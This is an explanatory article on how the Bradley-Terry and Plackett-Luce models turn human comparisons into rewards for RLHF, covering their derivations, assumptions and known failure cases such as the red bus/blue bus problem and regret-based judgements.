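# The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models in reward learning from comparisons, and the preferences they cannot represent

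## How are comparisons turned into a reward?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each option a hidden score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one option beats the other. Researchers have used it to rate chess players, wines, scientific journals and universities. The Plackett-Luce model extends it from pairs to rankings of three or more options. Since 2017, the Bradley-Terry model has been the usual way in machine learning to turn people's judgements into a reward, the number that a training algorithm tries to increase.

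### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, so somebody has to specify the reward first. In a video game, the score can be the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer to a question, but most people can recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used that ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A judge (whoever makes a comparison, whether a person or a model used as a labeller) watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With 900 such choices, collected in under an hour, they trained a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

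*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used comparisons instead of scores mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. The paper reports this as experience and gives no figure for it. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to the true totals. On the robotics tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale; on Atari games neither was consistently better. That is decent evidence that comparisons make a good training signal, but it doesn't test how consistent people are. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also gives inconsistent reward values as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time.

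A comparison carries less information than a trustworthy score would. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response a judge chooses is often incorrect. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

### The three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that puts such comparisons to work. The best-known version for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to make InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with a language model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people, and then went on as follows. (Many descriptions count the imitation as a step of its own and merge the first two steps below.)

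1. Collect comparisons. The options are now responses to a prompt. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses breaks up into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a trained function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score.
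3. Train the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. It generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well.

The third step also needs a brake, because a policy that chases a learned reward without limit ends up exploiting its errors. The usual objective is

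$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the second term penalises the policy π for moving away from its starting point π_ref. The number β sets how much that movement costs. No judge takes part at this stage. Whatever the policy learns about people's preferences, it learns through the single number r.

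### The formula

A preference profile is the collected preferences of a group of judges over a set of options. The win probability P(i over j) is the chance that a judge comparing options i and j prefers i. The randomness may come from one judge being inconsistent or from several judges disagreeing, and it is impossible to tell which from the data when each pair has only one label. The odds are P(i over j) divided by P(j over i), and their logarithm, the log-odds, is zero when both options are equally likely to be preferred and positive when i is more likely to be preferred.

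The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a positive strength p and sets

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An option with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Machine learning papers nearly always replace the strength with its logarithm, the reward r, so that p = e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^{r_i} then gives the second form,

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_j - r_i}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

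The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In this form, the log-odds that i is preferred to j are r_i − r_j. Elo chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale. A 400-point difference in Elo corresponds to odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

| Difference in reward | Odds | Win probability | Difference in Elo points |
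|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 521 |

Suppose judges prefer response A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The model then places A's reward 1 above B's and B's 1 above C's. A is therefore 2 above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Much of the model's appeal is that a modest number of comparisons is enough to place every option on one scale, provided that chains of comparisons link them all.

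Bradley-Terry is also a strong assumption. Under the model, the option with the higher reward is always preferred more than half the time. Preferences must therefore be transitive, meaning that if i is preferred to j more than half the time, and j to k, then i is also preferred to k more than half the time, so the model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Bradley-Terry is much stricter than transitivity, because the probabilities for i against j and j against k also fix the exact probability for i against k.

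### The loss is logistic regression

Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the formula gives the observed choice a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for that comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

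Training minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how this works for a fixed list of options. Each comparison between i and j becomes a row of data with +1 in the column for i, −1 in the column for j and zeros elsewhere, and the regression coefficients are the rewards. A reward model for language has no fixed list, since almost every response is new. Its last layer typically computes r = w·h + b, where h is a vector summarising the prompt and response, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The difference between two rewards is w·(h_w − h_l), where h_w and h_l are the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, because b cancels. The last layer therefore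 performs logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors, while the rest of the network learns which vectors to produce.

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred response 1 lower. Each pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these cases. The weight is larger for pairs in the wrong order than for pairs with similar scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which prints the same formula, describes the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores.

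Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and a share q of them prefers the first. The average loss is lowest when σ(r_1 − r_2) = q, which means that the difference in reward equals the observed log-odds. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the rates in the data. An exact match is always possible for a single pair unless the judges are unanimous. With three or more options, the same rewards have to fit every pair, so an exact match may not exist.

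If every judge prefers the first response, the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so no finite rewards minimize it. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the classical condition for finite scores: however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten one in the other. A single ranking of the responses to one prompt always breaks this condition, because the top response never loses. In practice, the network's shared parameters limit how far it can separate each pair, and developers stop training early, most commonly after a single pass over the data, according to Lambert. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that judges answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

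### The zero and the unit of reward

Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the win probabilities and the loss don't change either. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is on the scale, and a reward of 3 can be judged good or bad only relative to another reward. Fang and colleagues list the usual conventions for choosing the zero, which are to make the rewards sum to zero or to set one option's reward to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

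For language models, the comparisons leave more than one constant undetermined. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. In principle this does not affect the policy, because a constant shared by every response to a prompt does not change which of them is worth making more likely.

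Multiplying every reward by a constant does change the predictions. Doubling them, for example, raises a predicted 73% to 88%, so the reward scale has a unit, and the noise in the judges' choices sets it. Two groups of judges might agree about which of two responses is better, but a careful group might pick it 88% of the time and a hurried group 73%. For the same two responses, the reward difference is then 2 in the careful group's data and 1 in the hurried group's. The formula could include the judges' consistency as a factor k, giving σ(k(r_i − r_j)), but doubling k and halving the rewards would give identical predictions. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine k and the scale of the rewards separately, so the standard formula sets k = 1.

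Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which can be used to estimate the size of a typical difference in reward. If every pair had the same win probability p, two independent judges would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that p is about 84% and the difference in reward is about 1.6. Real pairs vary from near ties to near-certain wins.

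Many labelling interfaces let a judge mark a response as slightly or much better, but Lambert notes that common practice is to reduce the answer to a win or loss. A small improvement that everyone notices then earns a larger reward than a big improvement that divides opinion. The scale of the rewards also affects training. In the objective above, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Noisier judges produce smaller reward differences, so the policy stays closer to where it started unless somebody adjusts β. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by rescaling their rewards to a constant spread, which discards the original unit.

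### From chess tournaments to language models

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever produces the stronger sensation at that moment. If the variation is normally distributed, the resulting probability curve is very close to the logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually similar. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, published what is now the Bradley-Terry formula. Little followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula, which was named after them.

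R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 by deriving the strengths from an axiom about how people choose from sets of any size. Some authors therefore call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The Plackett-Luce model is also named after Robin Plackett, for his 1975 paper on permutations.

Earlier work on training agents from human feedback often asked people to score an agent's actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss in deep reinforcement learning. They added up the predicted reward over each of two clips and applied the logistic function to the difference between the totals. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text and then for following instructions in general.

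The loss has hardly changed since. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still teaches reward modelling through pairwise comparison and the Bradley-Terry formula. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the formula the default objective for pairwise data, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents the same loss as the standard recipe, and the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book treats it as canonical. Meta tried a variant in Llama 2, adding a margin to the loss for strongly preferred responses, but dropped it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

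Developers now also train models on mathematics and code with rewards that a program can check, and some skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimization, the most widely used of these direct methods, starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula. The leading companies do not publish their full training methods, so "standard" here describes the open literature and the models whose developers have documented them.

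## What must be true of a judge for the softmax rule to hold?

Papers on reward learning usually write down the Bradley-Terry formula and move on. The formula is a claim about how judges behave, and it extends beyond pairs. When a judge picks one option from a menu S, the softmax rule gives option i the probability

$$P_S(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}},$$

so each option's chance is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options on the menu, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Mathematicians have reached the rule from quite different premises. Comparing the derivations shows how much a reward model takes for granted about the people who label its data.

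### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom is about what happens to a judge's choices when some options leave the menu. Let T be the full menu and S a smaller one taken from it. The axiom requires that

$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

Suppose a person who is offered coffee, tea and milk chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. If the milk runs out, then under the axiom the person chooses coffee 50/80, or 62.5%, of the time and tea 37.5%. The odds of coffee against tea are 5 to 3 in both cases.

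The softmax rule follows almost at once. Give each option a strength p_i = c·P_T(i), where c is any positive number. Substitute these strengths into the axiom and c cancels, which leaves P_S(i) = p_i / Σp_k. Setting r_i = log p_i then gives the softmax rule. The argument also runs backwards, since any judge who follows the softmax rule satisfies the axiom. (All the probabilities have to lie strictly between 0 and 1, or the logarithms don't exist.)

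The choice probabilities determine the strengths up to the multiplier c. The strengths therefore form a ratio scale, like length, where one plank is three times as long as another whether they are measured in feet or metres. Reward is the logarithm of strength, so the arbitrary multiplier becomes an arbitrary additive constant, and the zero of reward is arbitrary too.

According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce defended the axiom by imagining that a person first narrows the menu to a subset S and then chooses within S. He argued that for a simple decision, this intermediate step should not change the probability of each final choice, but he accepted that for complex choices the intermediate categories probably do matter. A judge comparing two long answers to a medical question is hardly making a simple decision, so Luce's defence covers that case poorly.

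A judge who only compares pairs has to meet a weaker condition, which is that odds multiply along a chain. Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to a 1955 paper by Good. If the odds of choosing coffee over tea are 5 to 3 and the odds of choosing tea over milk are 3 to 2, then the odds of choosing coffee over milk must be 5 to 2. A set of win probabilities fits the Bradley-Terry model if and only if it meets this condition.

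### Reward plus noise

The second derivation starts from Thurstone's idea that a judge's impressions fluctuate. The judge's impression of option i is r_i + ε_i, a fixed reward plus random noise, and the judge picks the option with the largest total. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the noise was normally distributed and suggested that others try different distributions.

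One shape gives the softmax rule exactly. It is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). It has a single peak, a longer tail on the right than on the left, and a standard deviation of about 1.28. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, credited to Holman and Marley, which turns the choice into a race:

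1. Let Y be a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and mean 1. Then −log Y has the Gumbel distribution.
2. Write each reward as r_i = log p_i. The judge's impression is then log p_i − log Y_i, or −log(Y_i / p_i). The option with the largest impression is the one with the smallest Y_i / p_i.
3. Y_i / p_i is also an exponential waiting time, but it runs p_i times as fast. Each option therefore has an alarm clock, and the judge picks whichever rings first.
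4. Option i wins if its clock rings at some time t while all the others are still silent. Adding up over every possible t gives

$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i t} \prod_{k \neq i} e^{-p_k t}\, dt = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why a judge's noise might be Gumbel. Suppose an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the judge registers their average, the noise tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the judge registers only the strongest, which would be the most striking thing about a response, the noise typically tends towards a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

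The two kinds of judge give nearly the same results in pairwise comparisons. Suppose responses are ranked so that each is preferred to the next 73% of the time. For responses two places apart, Bradley-Terry predicts 88% and Thurstone's model 89%. For responses three places apart, they predict 95% and 97%. The difference matters mainly for lopsided pairs. At four places apart, the weaker response wins 1.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone.

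Yellott showed when the softmax rule requires Gumbel noise. When a judge compares two options, only the difference between their noise terms affects the choice, and the softmax rule holds exactly when that difference follows a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise produces a logistic difference, but so do some other distributions, which Yellott calls "not at all appealing". If the judge also chooses among three options at a time, only Gumbel noise works. The theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. Without independence, nobody can recover the noise distribution from choices, because a mood that raises every option's score equally doesn't change any choice.

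Yellott also found a weaker condition that singles out the Gumbel distribution. If k identical servings of each drink replace the single cup of coffee, cup of tea and glass of milk, it seems reasonable that a person's chance of ending up with coffee should stay the same for every k. Among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this, because the largest of k Gumbel draws is distributed like a single draw shifted up by log k, and every drink gets the same shift. With normal noise, the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, so extra servings help the favourite. A drink that wins 73% of the time against one rival would then win roughly 85% of the time with ten servings of each.

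The comparisons that train most reward models cannot show that judges have Gumbel noise, but Bradley-Terry only requires the difference between the noise on two responses to be logistic. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that even this is more than necessary, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but the usual RLHF objective trades reward against distance from the starting policy, so the sizes of the reward differences also matter.

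Sun and colleagues also describe a possible source of the noise when many people label the data. In their account, each response has a fixed true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. The annotator always picks the response with the higher total, so the only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair. For Bradley-Terry to follow, the difference between an annotator's two biases must have the same logistic distribution across annotators for every pair of responses. Independent Gumbel biases with equal spread would guarantee this, but real tastes may not fit that pattern. If some annotators like short answers and others like long ones, this difference varies with their tastes when a short answer is compared with a long one, but the length preference cancels out when both answers are short.

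### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, leave the judge out of it. They start from the dataset, a list of prompts that each come with a winning and a losing response. Suppose that for a given prompt the winner comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser comes independently from another, p₋. The dataset then contains "y beats z" with probability p₊(y)p₋(z) and "z beats y" with probability p₊(z)p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

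$$\frac{P(y \text{ over } z)}{P(z \text{ over } y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(z)/p_-(z)}.$$

This is a ratio of two strengths, so Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with reward r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). For example:

| Response | Share of winners | Share of losers | Strength | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | −1.61 |

A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of draws and loses to B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A therefore wins 75% of the draws in which one beats the other, which matches strengths of 3 and 1.

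Here the reward measures how much more typical a response is of winners than of losers. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can ensure the independence by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The fit is then exact, but the recovered reward detects which generator wrote the text. If the good generator usually opens with the same phrase, that phrase raises the reward whether or not anyone likes it.

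In the second half of Theorem 4.4, Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever a set of win probabilities fits Bradley-Terry, *some* dataset with independent winners and losers has the same win probabilities. In the actual dataset, winners and losers need not be independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose half of a policy's responses have strength 9 and half have strength 1, and a perfect Bradley-Terry judge compares random pairs. When the loser is weak, the winner is strong 64% of the time. When the loser is strong, the winner is strong 83% of the time. Winners and losers are therefore dependent, even though the model fits exactly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for independence to diagnose misfit, though they say only that strong violations suggest the model *may* be wrong. That check would flag this judge, so independence is more useful for constructing data that fits the model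 than for testing existing data.

### The separate assumptions

The first two derivations together rest on five assumptions about judges. A judge can satisfy one and break another.

1. Each option has one score. Suppose response A is correct but dull, B is polished but contains a false date, and C is vague and dull. Next to A, which gives the right date, B's error stands out, and A wins 70% of the time. Next to C nobody notices it, and B wins 80%. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. If judges find A only a little better than C, the true figure might be 60%. B has no single score, because its apparent quality depends on its neighbour.

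2. The other options on offer have no effect on the odds between two of them. Coffee against tea stays at 5 to 3 with or without milk. Judges who only compare pairs never put this to the test directly, but anyone who uses their rewards to predict a choice from a longer list relies on it.

3. The noise is the same for every pair. Let A be 1 unit of reward better than B, and B 1 unit better than C, with all three about equally easy to read side by side except for A and C, which differ so much in format that the noise doubles. A then beats C 73% of the time, when the model expects 88%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each response a whole distribution of scores, and notes that Bradley-Terry is the special case of Gumbel scores with a fixed shape. The resulting models were 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate on benchmarks than earlier reward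 models, but they also differed in output format and training, so the gain says little about the noise alone.

4. Comparisons are independent of one another. A judge who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs, and misreading one response can spoil eight of them together. The loss counts these as eight separate pieces of evidence. Over many judges the win probabilities may still come out right, but the data are thinner than the number of pairs suggests.

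5. All judges share one reward. Suppose half the judges put A 2 units above B and B 2 units above C, while the other half cannot tell the three apart. Each half fits Bradley-Terry perfectly. Pooled, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69%, so the model predicts 83% for A over C. The pooled figure is 74%.

In four of these five examples, the problem shows up only when a third response is compared with the other two, and reward datasets seldom include those comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, about 130 models appeared in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. Contest organisers can therefore check the assumptions against their data, but most people who train reward models would have to collect new labels first.

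### Red bus, blue bus

The best-known objection to the softmax rule comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, though economists now usually tell it with buses.

A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and so drives half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from the paint. Asked about any two of the three options, the commuter is indifferent, so all three have the same reward. The softmax rule gives each a third:

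| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, by the softmax rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, for a sensible commuter | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under the softmax rule, repainting some of the buses would lead a third of drivers to stop driving. The rule passes Yellott's test in the drinks example, where every option gains copies, but fails here because only the bus is copied.

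The softmax rule fails here because it assumes that the noise is independent across options. Whatever puts the commuter off buses on a given morning applies to both colours, so the two buses amount to one random draw. The softmax rule gives each bus its own draw, so adding the second bus wrongly raises the chance that the commuter takes a bus. A model with correlated noise can avoid this. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes the standard one, the multinomial probit, which uses correlated normal noise.

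Exact duplicates cause no problems when judges compare only pairs. If judges are evenly split between a third response and either of two duplicates, all three pairwise win probabilities are 50%, and equal rewards reproduce them. Duplicates become a problem when a judge chooses from more than two responses, or when somebody uses rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons to predict such a choice. If nine of ten responses paraphrase the same answer and the tenth takes a different view, equal rewards give the tenth a 10% chance of coming first, even if half the judges would pick it.

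Near-duplicates are worse, because they break the model for pairs as well. For example, judges might compare a draft, the same draft with a typo corrected, and an unrelated response. They split evenly between the original draft and the unrelated response, but pick the corrected draft over the original 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that the corrected draft should also beat the unrelated response 95% of the time, though fixing one typo might move that figure only from 50% to 51%. The two drafts share nearly all their noise, so it cancels when a judge compares them, and the typo decides the choice.

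Pukdee and colleagues say Bradley-Terry may not suit some data, such as pairs made by editing a losing response into a winning one, and the typo example shows why. A reward model trained on both edited and ordinary pairs has to use one scale for both, so it will tend to overrate whatever the editors fixed.

### Comparing behaviour over time

When judges compare clips of a robot instead of finished answers, the model also needs an assumption about how the moments in a clip combine into a single score. Christiano and colleagues summed the rewards across each clip, which assumes that judges compare the total reward the robot earned in each one.

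In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption that people judge clips by their summed reward. In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip includes no penalty yet, while the second includes a small one for the scrape, so the summed reward is higher for the car that is about to hit the wall.

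Their alternative is that judges compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the total reward that an agent can still collect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from there. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\textstyle\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

The regret model still uses the logistic function, and the clip with lower regret is more likely to win. Suppose a van loses 1 unit of reward per step and is five steps from its destination, so V* is −5. Driving two steps towards the destination costs 2 units of reward and leaves V* at −3, so the regret is 0. Driving two steps away also costs 2 but leaves V* at −7, so the regret is 4. The two clips have the same summed reward, but under the regret model judges prefer the clip that moves towards the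 destination 98% of the time. When an action's result is uncertain, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected outcome, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one are equally bad decisions.

They tested both accounts on people recruited online. Participants learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with a large reward for reaching the destination and an equally large penalty for hitting a sheep, and then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.69 for a coin-flip model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the participant's actual choice. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

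Rewards learned from these preferences with the regret model also led to somewhat better driving. With training sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The team had collected a second batch of data solely to help the summed-reward model, so the comparison was not biased against it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

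This evidence comes from one game, and the participants had been taught its rewards in dollars. The regret account also requires judges to recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a game in which the best move is often hard to find. They suspect that people can judge either by outcomes or by the quality of decisions, depending on the instructions and the interface.

Their mathematical results, which don't depend on how people behave, show that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which behaviour is best, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't. The simplest failure comes from adding a constant to the reward for every step. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so no comparison changes. But if the van's −1 per step becomes +1, the best plan is to drive around forever. Another failure occurs when judges make no errors. Suppose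 a gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount with equal chances, and the safe choice gives 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who never errs ranks the outcomes as win, safe, loss in both cases, so the comparisons cannot distinguish them. A noisy judge's error rates would reveal the sizes of the win and the loss.

The dispute matters less for language models. The two accounts give identical predictions when two clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet those conditions if the conversation stops there. If it continues, the predictions can differ again, because an answer that asks a useful question may receive no immediate reward but still leave the conversation in a better state.

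*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when judges compare regret but the researcher assumes they compare summed reward. The case matters, according to the paper, because regret predicts people's preferences better, yet most recent work still assumes summed reward. An action's optimal advantage is its value minus that of the best available action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. The regret model is therefore the summed-reward formula with advantage in place of reward, and a researcher who fits the usual model to such judges learns the advantage but treats it as the reward. In principle, an agent that maximises total advantage still acts well, because the highest possible total is zero and only an unbroken run of best actions reaches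 it. But the undetermined constant can change which behaviour scores highest. If the fit puts every step 0.1 too high and the agent can choose when to finish, it does best by never finishing.

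## How does Plackett-Luce extend the model to rankings?

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the full menu by the softmax rule, removes it, picks the best of the remainder by the same rule, and carries on until one response is left. Luce's choice axiom is what lets each response keep the same reward as the menu shrinks. If i₁ is the response in first place, i₂ the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the separate choices:

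$$P(i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{r_{i_m}}}.$$

The product stops at K − 1 because only one response remains for the last place. With two responses, the product has a single factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Let A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, which correspond to rewards of 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The judge produces the ranking A, B, C by picking A from all three, with probability 3/6, and then B from the remaining two, with probability 2/3.

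| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

A judge can also rank only the best few responses. The probability of this partial ranking is the product of the first few factors, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) builds training objectives for this format, in which the number of responses can vary by prompt.

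### Rankings and pairs

A ranks above B in three of the six rankings, whose probabilities add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5. Bradley-Terry gives the same probability, 3/(3 + 2). The other pairs match too, with A above C 3/4 of the time and B above C 2/3 of the time.

This holds for any strengths. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that within any subset of the menu, an option ranks highest with probability equal to its strength divided by the subset's total strength. The race from Yellott's proof explains why, if the ranking is the order in which the alarm clocks ring. Exponential clocks are memoryless, so after the first one rings, the others continue as if they had just started. Whether A's clock rings before B's doesn't depend on C's. The same fact makes it possible to generate rankings from the model quickly by adding Gumbel noise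 to every reward and sorting.

So Plackett-Luce implies Bradley-Terry for every pair, but the converse is false. The probabilities of the six rankings must add up to 1, which leaves five free numbers, and the three win probabilities put only three constraints on them. In a ranking and its reverse, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, each response beats each other response once. One can therefore take 1/15 from the probability of each of these rankings and add it to another ranking and its reverse, A, C, B and B, C, A, without changing any win probability. The ranking C, B, A now never occurs, and B comes first 40% of the time instead of 33%. Bradley-Terry still fits every pair exactly, with the same strengths of 3, 2 and 1, but Plackett-Luce no longer fits the rankings.

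### Picking the worst first

Some judges probably work from the bottom up, rejecting the worst response, then the worst of the rest. To model this with the softmax rule, we can give each response a "badness" of 1 divided by its strength. A, B and C then have badness 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The pairwise win probabilities stay the same. Between A and B, for example, the judge still rejects B with probability (1/2)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 3/5.

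The probabilities of the rankings change. To produce the ranking A, B, C, the judge must first reject C, with probability 1/(1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 6/11, and then reject B, with probability 3/5. The product is 18/55, or 32.7%, instead of 33.3%.

| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% | 12.1% |
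| C, A, B | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| C, B, A | 6.7% | 6.1% |

A different choice of badness would not remove the disagreement, because the win probabilities already fix the ratios of badness between options. With three or more options, the two procedures give every ranking the same probability only if all the strengths are equal. Bradley-Terry avoids this problem because it compares only two options, so picking the better one is the same as rejecting the worse one.

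The worst-first judge has reversed Gumbel noise, with the long tail on the left. A response therefore occasionally looks far worse than it is, whereas under best-first picking it occasionally looks far better. A judge who reads answers mainly to catch errors may be closer to the worst-first model, but we could not tell this from pairwise labels alone.

### Two ways to train on a ranking

The direct way to fit a reward model to rankings is to minimise the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of each ranking. The alternative is to split each ranking of K responses into all its pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both.

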